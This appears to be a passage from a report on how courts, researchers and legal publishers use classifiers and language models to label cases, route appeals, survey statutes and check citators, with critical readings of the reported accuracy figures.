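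The researchers report that dispute resolution is the second-largest area of summary judgment and that civil mediation is one of its main topics. They suggest that courts use summary judgment where mediation has ended or is not feasible. But the hand checks covered only about one case in nine, and in that sample roughly five out of six "civil mediation" labels were wrong. Much of the apparent mediation in the full collection is therefore probably contract law and other subjects. Despite an overall accuracy of 87%, the labels for this topic are too unreliable to support a conclusion about it.

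The invented categories did less damage. The four in the sample were "Confidentiality", "Partnerships", "Restitution" and "Costs". Across the whole collection, the researchers corrected 58 labels that were not on the list, just under 2%. Most only reworded a real category, such as "Fraud – crime" for "Crime – fraud". Others were narrower than anything on the list, and some of these suggest that it has gaps. The researchers moved "Restitution" (the law on giving back gains that a person should not keep) into contract, but it is a separate area of law in the Singapore judgments that Soh and colleagues used. Developers can now restrict an LLM's output to the permitted names, which prevents invented categories but also removes a useful hint that the list lacks a heading.

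Sargeant and colleagues treat 87.13% as an upper bound, because some of the 3,078 cases may not be about summary judgment at all. An earlier classification had picked them out of a larger collection with a weighted F1 score of 0.94, and the topic labels had a weighted F1 score of 0.89. The researchers multiplied the two:

0.94 × 0.89 = 0.8366

One error or the other may affect the remaining 16.34% of labels. This figure is a rough guide, because the calculation assumes that the two kinds of error are independent and treats an F1 score as the chance that a label is right, which it is not.

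The study tested only one model, now several generations old. Newer models would probably keep to the list better and make fewer outright mistakes. But the mediation errors came as much from the headings as from the model, so anyone repeating the study should revise those headings first, then check a fresh sample.

### EU laws and thousands of labels

Legislation often comes with good labels, because official indexers have been assigning them for decades. The labels for EU law come from EuroVoc, which has about 7,000 terms. *Computational Law* (2025), a survey of legal datasets, lists a 2019 collection of 57,000 EU laws in English, but even in a collection that large, many terms have only a handful of examples or none.

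A support vector machine or a fine-tuned BERT cannot learn a term that has no examples. A micro-averaged score hides this failure because common terms dominate it. Narrower categories also lower scores overall. *VICTOR* (Luz de Araujo, de Campos and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2018 test on US Supreme Court decisions in which the best model was right 72.4% of the time with 15 broad categories but only 31.9% with 279 narrow ones. LLMs have since outperformed the models in that test, but narrow categories still give a classifier more similar categories to confuse.

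An LLM can work from definitions instead of examples, but 7,000 definitions make a very long prompt, so a developer may prefer to split the task. The LLM can first choose among EuroVoc's 21 broad domains and then among the terms inside the chosen ones, or a search program can shortlist a few dozen likely terms for the LLM to choose from. Either way, the LLM can't choose a term that the first step left out. The developer should therefore measure that step's recall separately, and also score rare and common terms separately.

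### American tax statutes

A tax lawyer might only want to know whether a section of a statute is about tax. Ash, Guillot and Han (2021), in *Machine Extraction of Tax Laws from Legislative Texts*, trained a classifier to identify such sections in US state codes. They labelled about 662,000 sections, of which 6.9% concerned tax, by matching patterns in the headings, and a lawyer checked the results until the patterns worked well. The classifier then had to predict the labels from the body of each section, without the heading.

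The best model for identifying tax sections, a formula that weighs words and short phrases, was 95% accurate, but a program that labeled no sections as tax would have been 93% accurate. The model's precision was 78% and its recall only 43%. In the test set of about 132,000 sections, this means it found roughly 3,900 tax sections, missed about 5,200 and wrongly flagged about 1,100 others.

Some of the misses may come from how the researchers labeled the sections. A section counted as tax law if any heading above it mentioned tax, so a section called "Relief" in a chapter called "Taxation" got the label even if its own text hardly mentioned tax. A developer whose statutes still have their headings should include them in the classifier's input. Ash and colleagues could not, because they wanted to classify 2.5 million older state laws that had no section headings.

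A second classifier sorted the tax sections into nine groups, such as property, sales and income tax, with 73% accuracy. Licence taxes had the highest F1 score, 85%, although they were the smallest group, with 898 sections. Corporate taxes had three times as many sections, but the classifier found only 47% of them. Rarity was therefore not the main problem. Licence taxes probably have a more distinctive vocabulary, whereas corporate taxes share much of theirs with other taxes.

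To test the first classifier on the older laws, a lawyer labelled 100 sentences, 50 that it had marked as tax and 50 that it had not, without seeing its answers. The lawyer's labels matched the classifier's on 90. This figure is a poor guide to how much tax law it missed, because the classifier had rejected about 96% of the laws but only half of the sample. Even a small error rate among the rejected laws could mean that it missed more tax laws than it found.

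The misses mattered less to the researchers, who wanted to trace how much tax legislation states had passed over a century. The amount of text their classifiers marked as income-tax law rose sharply around the time a state began to collect income tax, while the amount marked as law on other taxes did not. A classifier that misses about the same share every year can still show a trend, but a lawyer who needs every tax provision in force could not rely on it.

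These scores date from 2021, and Ash and colleagues expected transformers to improve on them. An LLM can now read a whole section together with its headings. For a buyer, the 43% is therefore a warning about accuracy figures for rare categories, not an estimate of what current tools can find.

### Routing appeals at the Cour de cassation

Courts also sort filings before any judge has written a decision. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, has specialised chambers, and every civil appeal has to reach the right one. Until 2020, lawyers and magistrates in the court's documentation service took turns reading the *mémoire ampliatif*, the appellant's main written argument, and choosing a subject code that determined the chamber. Each had to know almost 200 codes.

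Since 2020, a classifier at France's Cour de cassation has first proposed which chamber should hear each case. According to the court's report on its use of AI (Cour de cassation, 2025), one data scientist built the tool in two months with help from the court's magistrates, but connecting it to the case-management system took a year. The conditions for training were unusually good because the pleadings follow strict drafting rules, which let a program find the relevant passages, and staff had been recording their routing decisions for 15 years. The developers trained the tool on about 100,000 pleadings, according to *La Cour de cassation face au numérique et à l'intelligence artificielle*, an article on the French government website Vie publique.

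The court puts the tool's success rate at about 90%. In *JuriBERT*, Douka, Abdine and colleagues (2021) trained transformers on French legal text and tested them on the same court's pleadings. Their best model chose the right chamber section out of eight 84% of the time. Part of the difference may be that choosing a section is harder than choosing a chamber, since a model that picks the wrong section of the right chamber still gets the chamber right. The court has also kept improving its tool by comparing the output with its staff's decisions.

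Douka and colleagues also faced the length problem, because a pleading is 10 to 30 pages long. On the advice of a lawyer at the court, they gave the models only the paragraphs that open with "ALORS QUE" ("whereas"), which contain the information needed for routing. These averaged about 800 tokens. On the finer task of choosing among almost 150 subjects, their best model reached 72%.

A misrouted appeal does little harm, because people check every one. Each chamber has a matching office in the documentation service, and that office receives a list of appeals the tool has already sorted. Lawyers there correct the tool's mistakes and add a detailed code, and judges in the chamber then check the result. The work goes faster because staff can concentrate on one chamber's codes. It still takes 25% to 40% of the time of 12 lawyers, equivalent to three to five full-time jobs.

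The court has considered removing or reducing the human check. It expected this to save substantial time but not to improve quality. The main obstacle was a lack of data, because the detailed scheme has more than 900 codes and the court did not have enough labelled pleadings for all of them. Staff would have had to produce new examples, which would have used up much of the time the court hoped to save.

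The court decided against automating a related task for a different reason. Its chambers tell the documentation service which legal questions interest them, and staff flag new appeals that raise those questions. The questions vary widely and change over time, so a classifier trained on past examples would flag the wrong appeals. The court thought a large language model might be able to do the task, but at a high cost and with a serious risk of worse results.

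The court has also experimented with labelling its own rulings, in a project with the research institute INRIA. One program generated the chain of keywords that heads a ruling, with a success rate of 75%. A second used those keywords to match similar rulings and succeeded 35% of the time. The court says newer versions do better, especially on recent rulings, in which the judges explain their reasons more fully.

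### VICTOR in Brazil

Brazil's Supreme Federal Court uses a classifier to match appeals to legal issues known as themes. Many of its cases are extraordinary appeals, in which a party argues that a lower court's ruling violates the Constitution. The court hears such an appeal only if the issue has wider importance, which Brazilian law calls "general repercussion". Once the court has ruled on a theme, lower courts apply the ruling to similar cases, so an appeal that matches an existing theme can go back to the lower court. A wrong match could deprive the appellant of a Supreme Court hearing, while sending a case to the wrong chamber in France usually causes a short delay.

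The court and the University of Brasília began developing VICTOR in 2017, and the court began introducing it in August 2018. The program first finds the main documents in a case file, such as the appeal and the judgment under appeal, and then looks for a theme that fits. Depieri and Meier, in *Artificial Intelligence In Brazilian Courts*, trace the best-known accuracy figure, 94.13%, to the court's management report for 2018. The figure applies only to sorting documents, which takes VICTOR about four seconds according to the same report. The court puts an employee's time for this task at 44 minutes.

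How good 94.13% is depends on the mix of documents. *Document classification using a Bi-LSTM to unclog Brazil's supreme court* (2018) describes an early collection from the project, in which four lawyers labelled 6,814 documents, many of them scans with stamps, stains and handwriting. About 41% of the sample fitted none of the five main types and was labelled "other". On such a mix, 94% would be a strong result. In the larger collection that Luz de Araujo and colleagues published two years later, 91% of the test pages were "other", so a program that always answered "other" would be 91% accurate.

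On that larger collection, the best method had an F1 score of 95% when the researchers weighted each type by its number of pages, and 75% when every type counted equally. It reached these scores by taking neighbouring pages into account, since a page from a judgment usually follows another page from the same judgment.

The researchers also tested how well programs could match appeals to themes, using 45,532 appeals. They kept the 28 most common themes and put all the others into a single extra category. The best method built many small decision trees, each correcting the mistakes of the ones before it. Its F1 score was 98% for one theme and 69% for another, so an overall average would be a poor guide to any particular appeal. The program did better when given every page than when given only the most informative documents, contrary to what the court's experts had expected.

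Court officials validate the themes that VICTOR suggests, according to IRCAI's *Victor*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools published with UNESCO. Coelho (2025), in *O sistema Victor e a abertura institucional do Supremo Tribunal Federal*, sent the court 11 questions about the system and concluded from the answers that it had made the work much faster, but that the court does not publish the program's suggestions. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often officials reject them. Depieri and Meier add that lawyers do not learn whether VICTOR assessed their case. An appellant whose case goes back to the lower court thus cannot know whether a program suggested the theme.

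It is also unclear whether the program is up to date. Depieri and Meier found no public information about updates, and the training appeals they could trace were from 2014 to 2017. The court has kept recognising new themes since then, and a classifier trained on an old list cannot suggest them. Maintenance is a problem across Brazil's courts, which had abandoned more than 65% of their recorded AI projects by the end of 2023.

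Two of the court's later tools do work that VICTOR does not. RAFA 2030, in use since 2022, labels cases by the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. It covers only four of the goals because the others were too rare in its training data, and court staff label most of the rest by hand. The court reports accuracy above 90% for the four and runs a public website with explanations and current statistics. VitorIA, launched in 2023, groups cases with similar wording, without a fixed list of themes, so that staff can spot new disputes. The court says it helped identify 4 new themes in 2023 and 19 in 2024.

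## Finding every statute on a question

A statutory survey lists every provision on a question. Legal publishers sell surveys of all fifty American states on common subjects, and reformers use such surveys to find laws that overlap or have outlived their purpose. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, cite an estimate that a careful survey done by hand takes about three months.

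### Why a survey is harder than a search

A lawyer looking for an authority can stop at the first provision that settles the question, but a survey has to find every relevant provision, and nobody knows in advance how many there are. In 1982 the US Department of Justice began counting federal crimes. After two years its lawyers had only a rough guess of about 3,000, and the official in charge later said that one could "die and [be] resurrected three times" without learning the true number. *What Is the Law?*, by Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, retells the story to introduce the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), a survey tool they developed at Stanford University.

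Finding every statute on a question is difficult partly because codes are long. The United States Code, which collects the federal statutes, has about 33 million words. Reading the right chapter is not enough, because provisions of one kind are scattered across a code. Duties to report to Congress, for example, appear in 50 of the US Code's 54 titles.

Keyword searches reduce the reading but find only provisions that contain the expected words. When Ruth Bader Ginsburg was a law professor in the 1970s, her students searched the US Code for sex discrimination using 59 keywords. *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) reports that the final report described its list as "extensive, but not exhaustive".

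A researcher surveying reports to Congress may read a relevant clause without recognising it. One clause in the title on foreign relations begins "Any efficiencies or cost savings achieved" and goes on to mention agencies moving to "the Corporation". A reader who saw only this clause could not tell that it concerns a report to Congress, because its sentence starts further up the section, with an order that the President send Congress a reorganisation plan covering the listed items. "The Corporation", a federal agency that finances development abroad, is defined elsewhere.

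### How STARA reads a code

STARA prepares each code before anyone asks a question about it. It first splits the code into its smallest numbered units, such as paragraphs and list items. One section of immigration law nests these units eight levels deep. STARA records where each unit sits, so that it can trace any item back to its paragraph, section, chapter and title.

Most of these units are too small for a language model to judge. In the developers' trials, passages under 100 words often lacked context, and passages over 2,000 words were too complex for the model to read reliably. The program therefore joins small neighbouring units and divides large ones, aiming for chunks of about 1,000 words. It then adds up to four things to each chunk:

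- **Headings** give the citation and the titles of the chapter and section above the chunk.
- **Definitions** cover any term in the chunk that the code defines elsewhere.
- **Lead-in clauses** supply the opening words of a sentence whose later parts are in the chunk.
- **Suffixes** supply later text that changes the chunk's meaning, such as an exception.

Section 41.4 of San Francisco's Administrative Code opens with "For purposes of this Chapter 41" and defines a series of terms, which the chapter's other sections use without repeating the definitions. A tool that only cut the code into pieces would give the model one of those other sections alone, and the model would read the terms in their everyday sense. STARA's program extracts each definition from section 41.4 and uses the opening phrase to determine that it applies throughout Chapter 41. It then attaches the definition to the chunks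 in that chapter that use the term, but not to chunks in other chapters that use the same word.

The user first describes what should count, preferably with examples of relevant and irrelevant provisions. An LLM rewrites this description as a rubric, a list of criteria for the model to apply in order. San Francisco's lawyers, for instance, wanted to find every "commission", meaning any board, committee, council, task force, working group or similar body, with several exceptions.

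Next, the system applies a keyword filter, usually broad enough to leave several thousand chunks. An LLM then compares the remaining chunks with the rubric one at a time. It labels each chunk relevant or irrelevant, gives a reason and extracts any details the user asked for, such as the penalty for a crime. The original tests used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, but a developer can substitute a newer one.

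Most legal research tools instead use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches a few documents and a language model answers from those. If 50 sections qualify and the search step fetches five, the model never receives the other 45. STARA's model reads everything that passes its filter, so the filter is the step most likely to miss a provision. A user can turn the filter off and pay for the model to read the whole code.

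### Tests on crimes, reports and commissions

Surani and colleagues compared STARA's results with three lists that people had already compiled: a 2019 count of crimes by two research organisations, an official list of reports kept by the Clerk of the House of Representatives, and a list of commissions from San Francisco's own records.

| Survey | Already listed | New finds | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
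| Federal crimes (sections) | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | 99.8% |
| Reports to Congress (sections) | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | 99.5% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 94% | 100% |

Recall here means the share of the older list that STARA also found. Surani and colleagues first removed provisions that legislators had repealed or moved, and they read every apparent miss in case the older list was wrong. But the 99.8% recall does not prove that STARA's list is complete. The 2019 researchers searched for typical phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned", so a crime in unusual language could escape both their search and STARA's keyword filter. Surani and colleagues acknowledge that both methods may miss the same crimes for this reason.

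To measure precision, the researchers read a random sample of 50 of STARA's results for each survey, rather than, for example, all 5,365 new sections on reports. With 49 of 50 correct, the true precision could be as low as about 89%. The samples also mixed new finds with provisions from the older lists, which people had already vetted. If 2% of the 1,983 crimes are wrong, that is about 40 entries, and most of them are probably among the 514 new ones. The error rate among the new crimes would then be closer to 8% than to 2%. By the same reasoning, as many as nine of the 33 new commissions could be mistakes.

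Duplicates are another problem, because STARA lists a provision again each time it comes up. An early version of the study reported 2,305 federal crimes, which the researchers corrected to 1,983 after finding that they had counted some sections more than once.

The researchers also ran an ablation study to measure how much each part of the design contributed. They started with a bare version, added parts in stages and ran each version on the crimes survey. The last column gives the share of 50 sampled provisions for which the model extracted the forbidden act, the seriousness of the crime and the penalty without an error or omission.

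| Version | Precision | Recall | Details right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text and a simple prompt | 58% | 99.0% | 28% |
| + rubric and examples | 76% | 98.7% | 32% |
| + lead-ins and suffixes | 96% | 98.4% | 70% |
| + headings, definitions and cross-references | 98% | 99.8% | 76% |

Recall was high even for the plainest version, because a provision that might create a crime is easy to spot. Rejecting similar provisions, such as civil fines and disciplinary rules, was harder, and the lead-ins and suffixes helped most with that. It is less clear how much the definitions helped. On Surani and colleagues' project page, the complete system has a precision of 96%, the same as the version before it, and in a sample of 50 a single provision makes a two-point difference. Even the complete system got a detail wrong or omitted one for about a quarter of the crimes. A lawyer could use its output to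 decide which sections to read, but should take the penalties from the sections themselves.

Three commercial tools did far worse on the crimes survey in early 2025, even though the researchers ran each three times and kept its best result. Google's Gemini Deep Research found 14.4% of the listed crimes, Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys 7.2% and OpenAI's Deep Research 4.4%. Westlaw's tool also returned 121 provisions that do not exist, more than half of its output according to Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*. These products gather some sources and summarise them, so they were poorly suited to finding nearly 2,000 provisions. Westlaw's tool is meant for comparing jurisdictions, but this task covered only one.

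### What San Francisco did with the lists

San Francisco wanted the list of commissions because nobody in the city government had a complete one. In November 2024 voters approved a task force to recommend which bodies the city should merge or abolish. STARA searched the municipal code and 15,833 city resolutions in 20 minutes, for 86 cents of computing. Two city employees each searched the Administrative Code for about two hours. One found 21 of its 35 known commissions and the other found 30. The researchers estimated from their pace that a full search by hand would take 8.5 to 13 hours and cost about $3,000. The comparison leaves out the time lawyers need to check STARA's list.

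The task force drew on STARA's results. In January 2026 it recommended eliminating or merging more than 40% of the city's 152 boards and commissions (Local News Matters, 2026). By March the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, seemed unlikely to adopt many of the recommendations (Maripuu, 2026).

In a second survey, STARA found 528 reports that San Francisco's laws require city departments to write. The City Attorney's Office asked the departments which ones still served a purpose. One law required a report on newspaper racks every two years, and another, 80 years old, required quarterly reports from a redevelopment agency that the city had since reorganised. In June 2025 the office introduced legislation to delete or merge 174 reports, 36% of those the city had the power to change, according to its *City Attorney Introduces Legislation to Modernize Municipal Code with Technology*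 (2025).

The proposal ran into opposition a year later. Mission Local (2026) reported that Supervisor Myrna Melgar agreed that most of the reports were outdated but questioned some of the cuts, including one to the tracking of equal pay for women. In July 2026 the board passed the 362-page ordinance by 7 votes to 4. According to Mission Local, opponents thought it was too broad for a single vote and worried about changes to reporting on surveillance. The supervisors' disagreement was not about the accuracy of STARA, which had made the list.

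Missing a report did little harm in this project, since an obsolete duty would have remained law. A company that uses a survey to find out which laws it must obey risks much more if the survey misses one.

In the federal survey, STARA identified 1,119 reports that a 2022 law requires agencies to publish on a government website, but only 42 of them were there. Another 98 appeared in the Congressional Record. The researchers looked for 55 of the others and found 12 online.

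### LaborBench and the commercial survey tools

The earlier tests each covered a single jurisdiction, but lawyers often want to compare all fifty states. Hariri and Ho built LaborBench, a benchmark for that kind of survey, from the US Department of Labor's comparison of state unemployment insurance laws. Every state runs its own scheme within a federal framework, so the states' laws address much the same issues in different words. About half a dozen government lawyers spend roughly six months updating the 200-page comparison. Hariri and Ho turned the 2023 edition into questions, such as whether a state lets people have income tax withheld from their benefits.

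They first tried ordinary RAG with models from 2024. In a sample of 30 answers, the search step fetched the right provision 93% of the time, but the model cited the right one only 73% of the time. Some misreadings were basic. Both Colorado and the federal government count a business as an employer if it employs someone on 20 days in different weeks. Google's Gemini model correctly gave Colorado's threshold as 20 days but misread the nearly identical federal wording as 20 weeks.

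*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, March 2026) tested STARA against Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, the survey tools of the two big American legal publishers. It asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions of 40 types and scored the answers against the Department of Labor's comparison.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering yes | 50% | 50% | 100% | 67% |
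| Ordinary RAG | 66% | 57% | 81% | 67% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% | 64% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% | 41% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% | 81% |
| STARA, after corrections | 92% | 94% | 89% | 91% |

The figures above come from the study's table, but the study's text gives an F1 score of 73% for always answering yes and an accuracy of 70% for ordinary RAG. The table also labels its RAG row the best earlier result, but the numbers match the average of Hariri and Ho's set-ups. Their most accurate set-up reached 72% accuracy, so STARA's lead over ordinary RAG before corrections was 11 points, not 17.

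Of the two commercial tools, Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the provisions it should have found, and a user would have no sign of the gaps. Westlaw AI found 91%, but half of its yes answers were wrong. On whether states offer an alternative way to calculate a worker's qualifying wages, it answered yes for 49 states, while the government lawyers had counted 38. A lawyer who checked that answer would have to read the law of nearly every state anyway.

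Westlaw AI often cited a law on a related but different subject. When asked whether Alaska may deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits, it answered yes and cited a statute on deductions for child support. For Tennessee, it described a 120-day deadline that does not appear in the section it cited.

Lexis+ AI's answers also depended on how many states the researchers asked about at once. They repeated 24 questions, asking about three states at a time instead of all fifty, and 12 of the answers changed. Accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%. The sample is small, but asking about a few states at a time takes little extra effort.

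### Omissions in the government's own survey

Afane and colleagues found that many of STARA's apparent mistakes were actually errors by the government lawyers. STARA had answered yes 181 times where the Department of Labor's comparison indicated no. The researchers read the statutes in all 181 cases and concluded that STARA was right in 135. Counting those as correct raised its accuracy from 83% to 92%.

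Most of the omissions are easy to verify. The Department of Labor listed financial hardship as the only ground on which California waives repayment of excess benefits. The state's code also lets people keep the money if they were not at fault and recovering it would be unfair, and it allows a waiver if an employer induced the overpayment. Michigan had nine omissions in 31 questions, while Arizona and Kentucky had none. The researchers suggest that the lawyers missed provisions that were unusually worded or hidden in definitions or cross-references.

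A few of the corrections are matters of judgement. The researchers credited STARA with finding a self-employment programme in Minnesota because it works like the programmes in the survey, although the state calls it something else. Missouri's rule on alternative wage calculations has conditions tied to a 2009 federal law. A different lawyer might have agreed with the Department of Labor on either one.

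Of the other 46 answers, 44 contained reasoning errors and two cited the wrong state's law. Many of the reasoning errors involved expired rules that were still printed in the code, such as a Michigan formula for benefit years that began before October 2000. Afane and colleagues attribute these partly to the questions, which did not specify whether expired rules counted. But a lawyer advising someone who has just lost a job would consider them plain mistakes. Anyone who commissions a survey should state the date for which the law must be correct.

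STARA's own misses had two main causes. The keyword filter removed some provisions with unfamiliar wording, and other rules were not in the statutes. Utah, Oregon and Nevada, for instance, let people look for part-time work under regulations or agency policy, which the government lawyers had included but STARA had not searched.

### How fair the comparison was

The tool, the benchmark and the test all came from the same Stanford group, and Daniel Ho is an author of all three papers. Afane and colleagues disclose that some of them worked on STARA. Other researchers can check the results by looking up the cited statutes, but the design favoured STARA in several ways.

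The researchers fully checked only STARA's errors, and say they lacked the time to check Westlaw AI's 596 apparent false alarms. On three questions where they checked all the tools, they upheld 7 of STARA's 9 disputed answers, 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 and 5 of Westlaw AI's 47. They also did not recheck cases where STARA and the government lawyers both answered no, so a provision that both missed still counts as a correct answer.

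The commercial tools' scores therefore still come from the uncorrected comparison. If both tools had answered yes in all 135 corrected cases, each would gain about eight points. Westlaw AI would reach 66% and Lexis+ AI 72%, still well below STARA.

The row for always answering yes may not be comparable with the rows for the commercial tools. Out of every 100 questions whose listed answer was yes, Westlaw AI got 91 right and missed 9. Half of its yes answers were wrong, so it also gave about 91 false ones, for a total of about 100 errors. Its overall error rate was 42%, so about 42% of the listed answers must have been yes. The other tools' scores imply the same share. Adding the 135 corrections raises it to 50%, which suggests that the researchers scored the always-yes row against the corrected answers and the commercial tools against the old ones. Against the old answers, always answering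 yes would have an F1 score of about 59%, lower than Westlaw AI's 64%. Always answering no would be 58% accurate, the same as Westlaw AI.

Westlaw AI was also at a disadvantage because it accepted no more than 300 characters per query. STARA and Lexis+ AI received the full background to each question, which ran to more than 1,500 characters for one on farm workers. The researchers had to leave the definitions of a farm and farm work out of the Westlaw prompt. They say all the systems got the same questions, but one of their two printed examples contradicts this. In that example, STARA and Lexis+ AI were asked about alcohol and drug rules, while Westlaw AI was asked which employers count in cases of gross misconduct. If that is more than a printing error, some of Westlaw AI's wrong answers were answers to a different question. The character limit was part of the product, though, so paying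 customers faced it too.

For the STARA test, the researchers also grouped the questions into batches of five and wrote a separate keyword filter for each batch, which an ordinary user would have to do themselves. The full test took days of computing, whereas the publishers advertise surveys that take minutes.

### What the publishers have done since

Neither publisher appears to have published a direct reply to the LaborBench results. In August 2026 a vice-president at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, argued that evaluators should test legal AI on the work lawyers do. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes a company benchmark in which experienced attorneys reviewed 50 complex tasks. The benchmark tests a different product, CoCounsel Legal, so it does not answer the criticism of the survey tool.

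LexisNexis has since added a survey feature to its Protégé assistant. UNC Law Library's *Coming Soon* (2026) compared it with two Westlaw tools in April, using a single request for a fifty-state survey on the intentional infliction of emotional distress. Protégé identified no statutes or regulations for most states. Westlaw's AI tool returned entries for more states, but not for Mississippi, where Protégé did. An older Westlaw tool, which relies on the publisher's index and uses no generative AI, returned results for all fifty.

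The longest list was not necessarily the best. American courts developed this ground for suing largely through their own decisions, so many states may have no statute on it. But a blank entry looks the same whether there is none or the tool missed it. The library advises users to compare tools where they can and to confirm the results with traditional research.

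## Tracing how later decisions treat statutes and precedents

A judge may have narrowed a provision of a statute, or a higher court may have rejected a decision that a lawyer plans to rely on. A list of statutes does not show these changes, so lawyers check for them with a citator. Editors still assign many of the citator's labels, though software is taking over parts of the work.

### What the flags mean

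The two main American citators are LexisNexis's Shepard's and KeyCite, which Westlaw introduced in the 1990s. Bloomberg Law has a third, BCite. Shepard's and KeyCite both mark a case with a coloured symbol followed by a phrase such as "overruled by" or "distinguished by" (Kirschenfeld, *Yellow Flag Fever*, 2016). According to LexisNexis's *Shepard's Signal vs. Westlaw KeyCite* (2026), a red flag in KeyCite means that the case is no longer good law, and a yellow flag means that it has had some negative treatment. Shepard's also has an orange signal for cases whose validity a court has questioned, a green one for positive treatment and a blue one for cases that later courts have analysed.

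Each symbol is based on a label that an editor picks after reading the later decision and working out how the judge treated the earlier one. Shepard's editors choose from a fixed, ranked list of phrases, while KeyCite takes its wording from the decisions. Kirschenfeld found the fixed list slightly more accurate. Outsiders do not know how much of this work software already does. One researcher assumed that a program generates KeyCite's phrases, but Kirschenfeld points out that nobody had verified this.

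A citator symbol applies to the whole decision, although a decision often settles several points of law. A red flag may concern a point irrelevant to the lawyer's case, so the lawyer has to read the later decision before ruling out the earlier one.

A needless warning normally just makes the lawyer do that reading. But if a citator misses an overruling, nothing prompts the lawyer to look, and the first person to notice may be the judge or the opposing lawyer. Niedringhaus, who reviewed research on citators for the online journal Jotwell, tells students that failing to use one can lead to a scolding from a judge, professional discipline or a malpractice claim. A lawyer who used one and got a wrong answer has a better excuse, but the client's argument still fails. Needless warnings can also do harm, because a lawyer in a hurry may drop a sound precedent over a yellow flag, and one who sees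 yellow flags everywhere may stop opening them.

### How often the citators are wrong

Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, published the best-known test of the three citators in 2018. He started with 73 decisions that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, published in January 1984. He then collected the 357 citing relationships (each a later decision citing one of the 73) that at least one citator had labelled negative.

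All three citators agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 of the 357 (15%). They agreed on the type of negative treatment in 40 (11%), according to Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026). Filevine sells a rival citator, but the letter quotes Hellyer directly.

Some of the disagreement could have come from one citator flagging harmless citations, so Hellyer read the decisions and judged each relationship himself. He counted it as a failure when a citator left out a negative relationship, marked it neutral or positive, or labeled it negative but described it wrongly. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) gives the failure rates as 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for BCite.

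The omissions tended to be unpublished decisions, which matter less to most lawyers. Wrong descriptions were more worrying. The US Supreme Court had later overruled four cases in the sample. Each citator mislabelled at least one of these overrulings, and one citator mislabelled three. Such a mistake could also cause errors in other labels that depended on it.

Hellyer judged the relationships alone, and another lawyer would have judged some of them differently. Before publication he showed his results to all three companies, and he answered some of their criticisms in the article. He replied to doubters that even if his own judgments are wrong, the citators contradict each other on almost 90% of the labels. The sample probably makes the citators look better than they are in one respect, because it could not include an overruling that all three had missed. It also covers one court and one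 month, so the rates may not hold for newer decisions.

Citators do much better when the later court is explicit. In 2011 a New Jersey law librarian searched for the phrase "we disapprove" and found 30 cases that a later court had at least partly disapproved. NJLLA's *Three citators* reports that Shepard's and KeyCite each flagged 29 of them, although two of KeyCite's flags were only yellow. BCite gave a red symbol to six and labeled 18 of the later decisions as positive. When the librarian rechecked that August, Bloomberg had changed five of those 18 to negative.

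No independent researcher appears to have repeated Hellyer's study on a similar scale since 2018. The most recent comparison is LexisNexis's own, from June 2026. Its staff searched Westlaw for "admissibility of evidence" and compared the symbols on the first 1,000 cases that appeared in both services. Shepard's put a symbol on 98.7% of the cases and KeyCite on 22.7%. The comparison did not test whether the symbols were right, and about half of the Shepard's symbols were the blue ones that only indicate analysis. LexisNexis also reports that the two services marked 26 and 24 cases as no longer good law, but not how many of these were the same cases.

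Filevine's product manager ran a smaller check in 2026 on a single New York mortgage case, *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel*. Westlaw listed 28 published decisions that treated it negatively and Lexis listed 13, with an overlap of about 41%. He concluded that a subscriber to either service might miss decisions found in the other. But 41% would fit 12 shared decisions out of 29 in total, in which case only one decision was listed by Lexis alone and 16 by Westlaw alone. He did not report which labels were correct.

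### Testing language models on Hellyer's data

Hellyer shared his annotations, and *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2025) used them to test whether LLMs could do the editors' job. Demir and Canbaz left out the 28 relationships that Hellyer had marked as ambiguous. They found the text of the later decisions for 239 of the remaining 329 in CourtListener, a free online collection.

Each model had to label how the later decision treated the earlier one. Demir and Canbaz scored the answers using both the citators' detailed labels, such as "questioned by" and "criticized by", and five broad ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched any label that Hellyer had considered acceptable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate on the broad labels (79.1%), and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was the most accurate on the detailed ones (67.7%).

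These figures are less impressive than they look because one label dominates. "Limited or distinguished" was an acceptable answer for 156 of the 239 relationships, so a program that always gave it would be 65% accurate. Gemini's results for each label were as follows:

| Broad label | Severity | Cases | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalidated (overruled or reversed) | 5 | 30 | 84% | 70% |
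| Criticised or questioned | 4 | 49 | 79% | 55% |
| Limited or distinguished | 3 | 156 | 95% | 80% |
| Conflict noted (courts disagree) | 2 | 16 | 35% | 75% |
| Neutral | 1 | 10 | 33% | 50% |

Gemini recognised 21 of the 30 invalidated precedents, a recall of 70%, and gave the other nine a milder label. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. Gemini also labelled about 15 relationships neutral, but only five of them were. A working citator would have shown no warning for the other ten.

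Demir and Canbaz write that GPT-5-mini never correctly predicted seven of the detailed labels, but their table shows six, one of which had no examples. The labels it missed entirely included "reversed by", with two examples, and "questioned by", with nine. It also recognised only 4 of the 36 relationships labelled "criticized by". Many of these mistakes would hardly matter to a lawyer, who would read the later decision whether the citator labelled the treatment "criticized" or "questioned".

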